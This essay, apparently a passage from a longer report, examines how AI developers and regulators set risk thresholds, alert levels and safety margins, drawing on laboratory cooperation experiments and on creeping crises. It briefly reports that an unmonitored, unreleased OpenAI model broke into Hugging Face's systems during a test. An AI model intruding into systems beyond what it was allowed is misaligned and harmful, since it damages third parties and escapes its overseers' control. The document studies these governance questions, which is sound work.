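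Under the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, signatories must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also calls for measurable risk tiers and safety margins. It has made companies write something about manipulation, but OpenAI's empty section shows that a legal duty to address a graded harm does not settle where the tiers should go.

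Safety frameworks do not always set a formal threshold where harm rises steeply with capability. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had formal thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattack. Two months later, an Anthropic model became the first to finish the British institute's simulated intrusion.

### Setting a price on influence

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposes a cost-effectiveness threshold for persuasion, which would compare how much influence the same money buys with and without AI. This comparison covers what opinion scores leave out, including the cost of finding people who will listen.

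The earlier estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a language model, compared with $100 without, means that a campaign can persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters for the same money. If a framework set its threshold at twice as many voters, analysts would disagree about whether models had already crossed it, because that falls within the estimated range. A threshold of ten times as many would be far above the range.

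The multiple is still somewhat arbitrary, as in the heap puzzle, but basing it on who could afford to cause the harm makes it less so. Changing 10,000 votes costs about $1 million by traditional methods, which political parties and governments can afford. If AI cut the cost to $5 a voter, a single person with $50,000 could do it. Far more people have $50,000 than have $1 million to spend on swaying an election, so the pool of possible attackers would grow quickly at around that price. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses the same idea, since it depends on whether a given actor could already achieve the harm at a given cost.

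The test's main weakness is that reliable prices come from real campaigns, so researchers get them only after the campaigns have taken place.

### Alerts and safety margins

A developer who expects a sharp threshold can set an earlier one as a warning. Google calls this an "alert threshold". It should be triggered early enough that the model does not reach a critical level between rounds of full testing. If progress speeds up and what Google calls the safety buffer becomes too thin, it may test more often or move the alert threshold.

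If safeguards take six months to build, full tests happen every three months and capability doubles every four months, capability can grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, before the safeguards are ready. The alert therefore has to sit at about a fifth of the capability at which harm begins, or about an eighth with the faster doubling time of 89 days.

This calculation does not depend on the steepness n. An alert on capability gives the same amount of warning whether harm then rises gradually or all at once, as long as someone knows roughly where the rise starts. However, measurement error matters a great deal. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon covered a twelvefold range, wider than either buffer.

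Google can also decide that a model that triggered an alert is still far from the critical level, and then raise the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but it could also be used to keep a release on schedule. The GovAI researcher objects that the framework does not specify who may block a release and commits Google to involving outside experts only "as needed".

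A safety margin shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under the precautionary rule that developers already apply to biological risk, a model is treated as past a threshold until its developer can rule that out. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold but cannot show that it is past one. As a model approaches a threshold, such a test stops ruling out the danger well before the danger is established. The margin is the gap between those two points.

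The margin gives a company extra time only once. After the company has failed to rule out a threshold, each later model fails the same test, and the result no longer shows how much closer the newer model is. The company then needs a harder test or a further threshold. Google seems to be reaching this stage. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that Google's assessment of its October 2026 model could not rule out several thresholds.

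Safety margins also suit sharp harms better than graded ones. A line set 20% below the known point where harm jumps has an obvious justification, but when harm rises gradually, the point the margin is measured from is arbitrary, so the resulting line is arbitrary too.

### What OpenAI did at its own line

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it concluded that Astra might already have reached that level.

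On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. An accident in July also pushed OpenAI to make the change. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

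The line did lead OpenAI to take expensive steps. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, besides pausing the Astra work described earlier, the company paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its strongest models, though the system requires about 20% more computing.

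But OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September without first updating its framework, and described the necessary safeguards in the same announcement. Whether this met the old rule depends on whether specifying safeguards alongside the rating counts as specifying them in time.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026, so its thresholds remain unknown. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it gave a Critical rating to a new model for security researchers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new procedures rather than new thresholds. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from sealed research environments to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public.

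Capability may grow in steps too small to show where to draw a line. A review at each stage partly avoids this problem because a release happens on a specific day, and the company can require evidence beforehand whether harm rises gradually or sharply. Reviewers still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Experiments with a hidden danger point

A company that stops at a line bears the commercial cost immediately, while its rivals share the benefit. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment on this problem, designed with climate change in mind, in which groups of ten people played for real money. Each player held ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players €0.05, less than the value of even a €0.10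 chip. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, every player lost €15.

When players knew that the danger point was 150, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the danger point was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed and groups almost always suffered the loss.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose a group is about to contribute exactly 150 chips and one player considers keeping a €1 chip. If the danger point is known to be 150, this saves the player €1 but costs them €15.05, so nobody has a reason to do it. If the danger point is uncertain, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid, so keeping it leaves them 80 cents better off. The missing chip costs the ten players €2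 in total, so the group would do best to contribute everything, even though each member does better by holding back.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertain range. Groups often stayed out of danger when the range was narrower than a dividing line, and almost inevitably crossed the danger point when it was wider. With the payoffs above, a €1 chip stops being worth keeping once the range is narrower than about 16 chips, so players would need to know a danger point near 150 to within about 5% either way. Narrowing the range slightly makes no difference when it is 100 chips wide, but may be enough to keep groups out of danger when it is 20.

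Groups also cooperate less when they doubt that the harm will happen. In an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), groups of six students had to contribute a total of €120 over ten rounds or risk losing their remaining money. They knew the target exactly. When failure carried a 90% chance of losing the money, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50%, one of ten did, and at 10%, none did.

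### How far this carries over to AI

AI developers are in the unfavourable version of the game because they do not know at which capability severe harm begins, and they disagree about how likely such harm is. The uncertainty is large. Most forecasters in the biological weapons study were wrong by more than five years about when AI would match a team of virologists.

In some ways the real situation is worse than the experiment. In the laboratory, a group could make up for one selfish player because it could reach 150 with 50 chips to spare. Other developers' restraint cannot make up for a rival that releases a dangerous model, since harm depends on the most capable system available. The players also bore the loss themselves, whereas most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would have no connection to the company whose model helped cause it.

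In other ways it is better. There are only a handful of leading developers, and governments can fine them. Developers can also learn about the danger point by testing each model, while the players had to commit their chips without any new information. Each test that narrows the range where that point could lie makes restraint more attractive to a company that cares about its own losses, as a narrower range would in the 2014 experiment.

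The laboratory results also give reason to expect that voluntary agreements will disappoint. Barrett and Dannenberg connect their findings to a paradox in climate policy, where countries agree on a common goal and then act as if unaware of the danger it is meant to avoid.

OpenAI's recent proposals are an attempt to make a hidden danger point visible. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists scores on a logarithmic scale of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and it expects more between 0.70 and 0.68.

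Perplexity falls smoothly, so a limit on it is an arbitrary line, placed where one company expects a sharp change. The company expects that change within a window 0.02 wide, a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki concedes that developers measure perplexity on different data, that it does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that longer reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. If two companies' measurements differ by more than 0.02, they will disagree about whether a model is inside the window.

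No other developer is known to have accepted the limits. Agreeing on a number would remove some of the uncertainty, but a company that exceeded the limit would face no consequences unless the danger actually began there or someone imposed a penalty. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay from the end of November in which OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The players who kept back their chips similarly had to decide without knowing what the others would do.

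### Harms that never reach a danger point

The experiments have little bearing on graded harm, which has no danger point to find. Political scientists have studied how governments handle such slow threats. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls them creeping crises: threats to things a society values, which develop over a long time, show up in smaller events along the way, attract intermittent attention, and never receive an adequate response.

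Governments had 70 years of warning about antibiotic resistance, many times longer than any reasonable response time, and still did too little. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. The World Health Organization's members adopted a global plan against resistance in 2015, and by 2019 resistant infections were directly causing an estimated 1.27 million deaths a year. Doctors could at least prove the cause by testing whether a patient's bacteria resisted a drug, but no such test shows that an AI system changed a voter's mind.

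Slow change also alters what people see as normal. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level, so a long decline looked like a series of small ones. He called this the shifting baseline.

OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks measure uplift against fixed baselines, but they also allow standards to loosen in response to rivals' releases. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools that existed in 2021, and Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. However, Google counts the added risk of a release as probably low if similar models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so openly, remains more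 protective than that developer, and does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk.

Each such decision can be right on its own. But if every release adds 5% to the harm that existing models make possible, the harm will have doubled after fifteen releases, even though no company will regard its own model as a meaningful increase. Comparing each model with the latest rival therefore brings back the problem of the heap.

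A fixed trigger on the harm itself would avoid this. A government could commit now to review its rules once AI-related losses reported to the FBI pass $2 billion in a year. They were about $893 million in 2025. The $2 billion figure is arbitrary, and better reporting by victims might set off the trigger early and lead to an unnecessary review. But officials would have to make a decision once losses passed that level, whereas in a slow crisis they can otherwise put it off every year.
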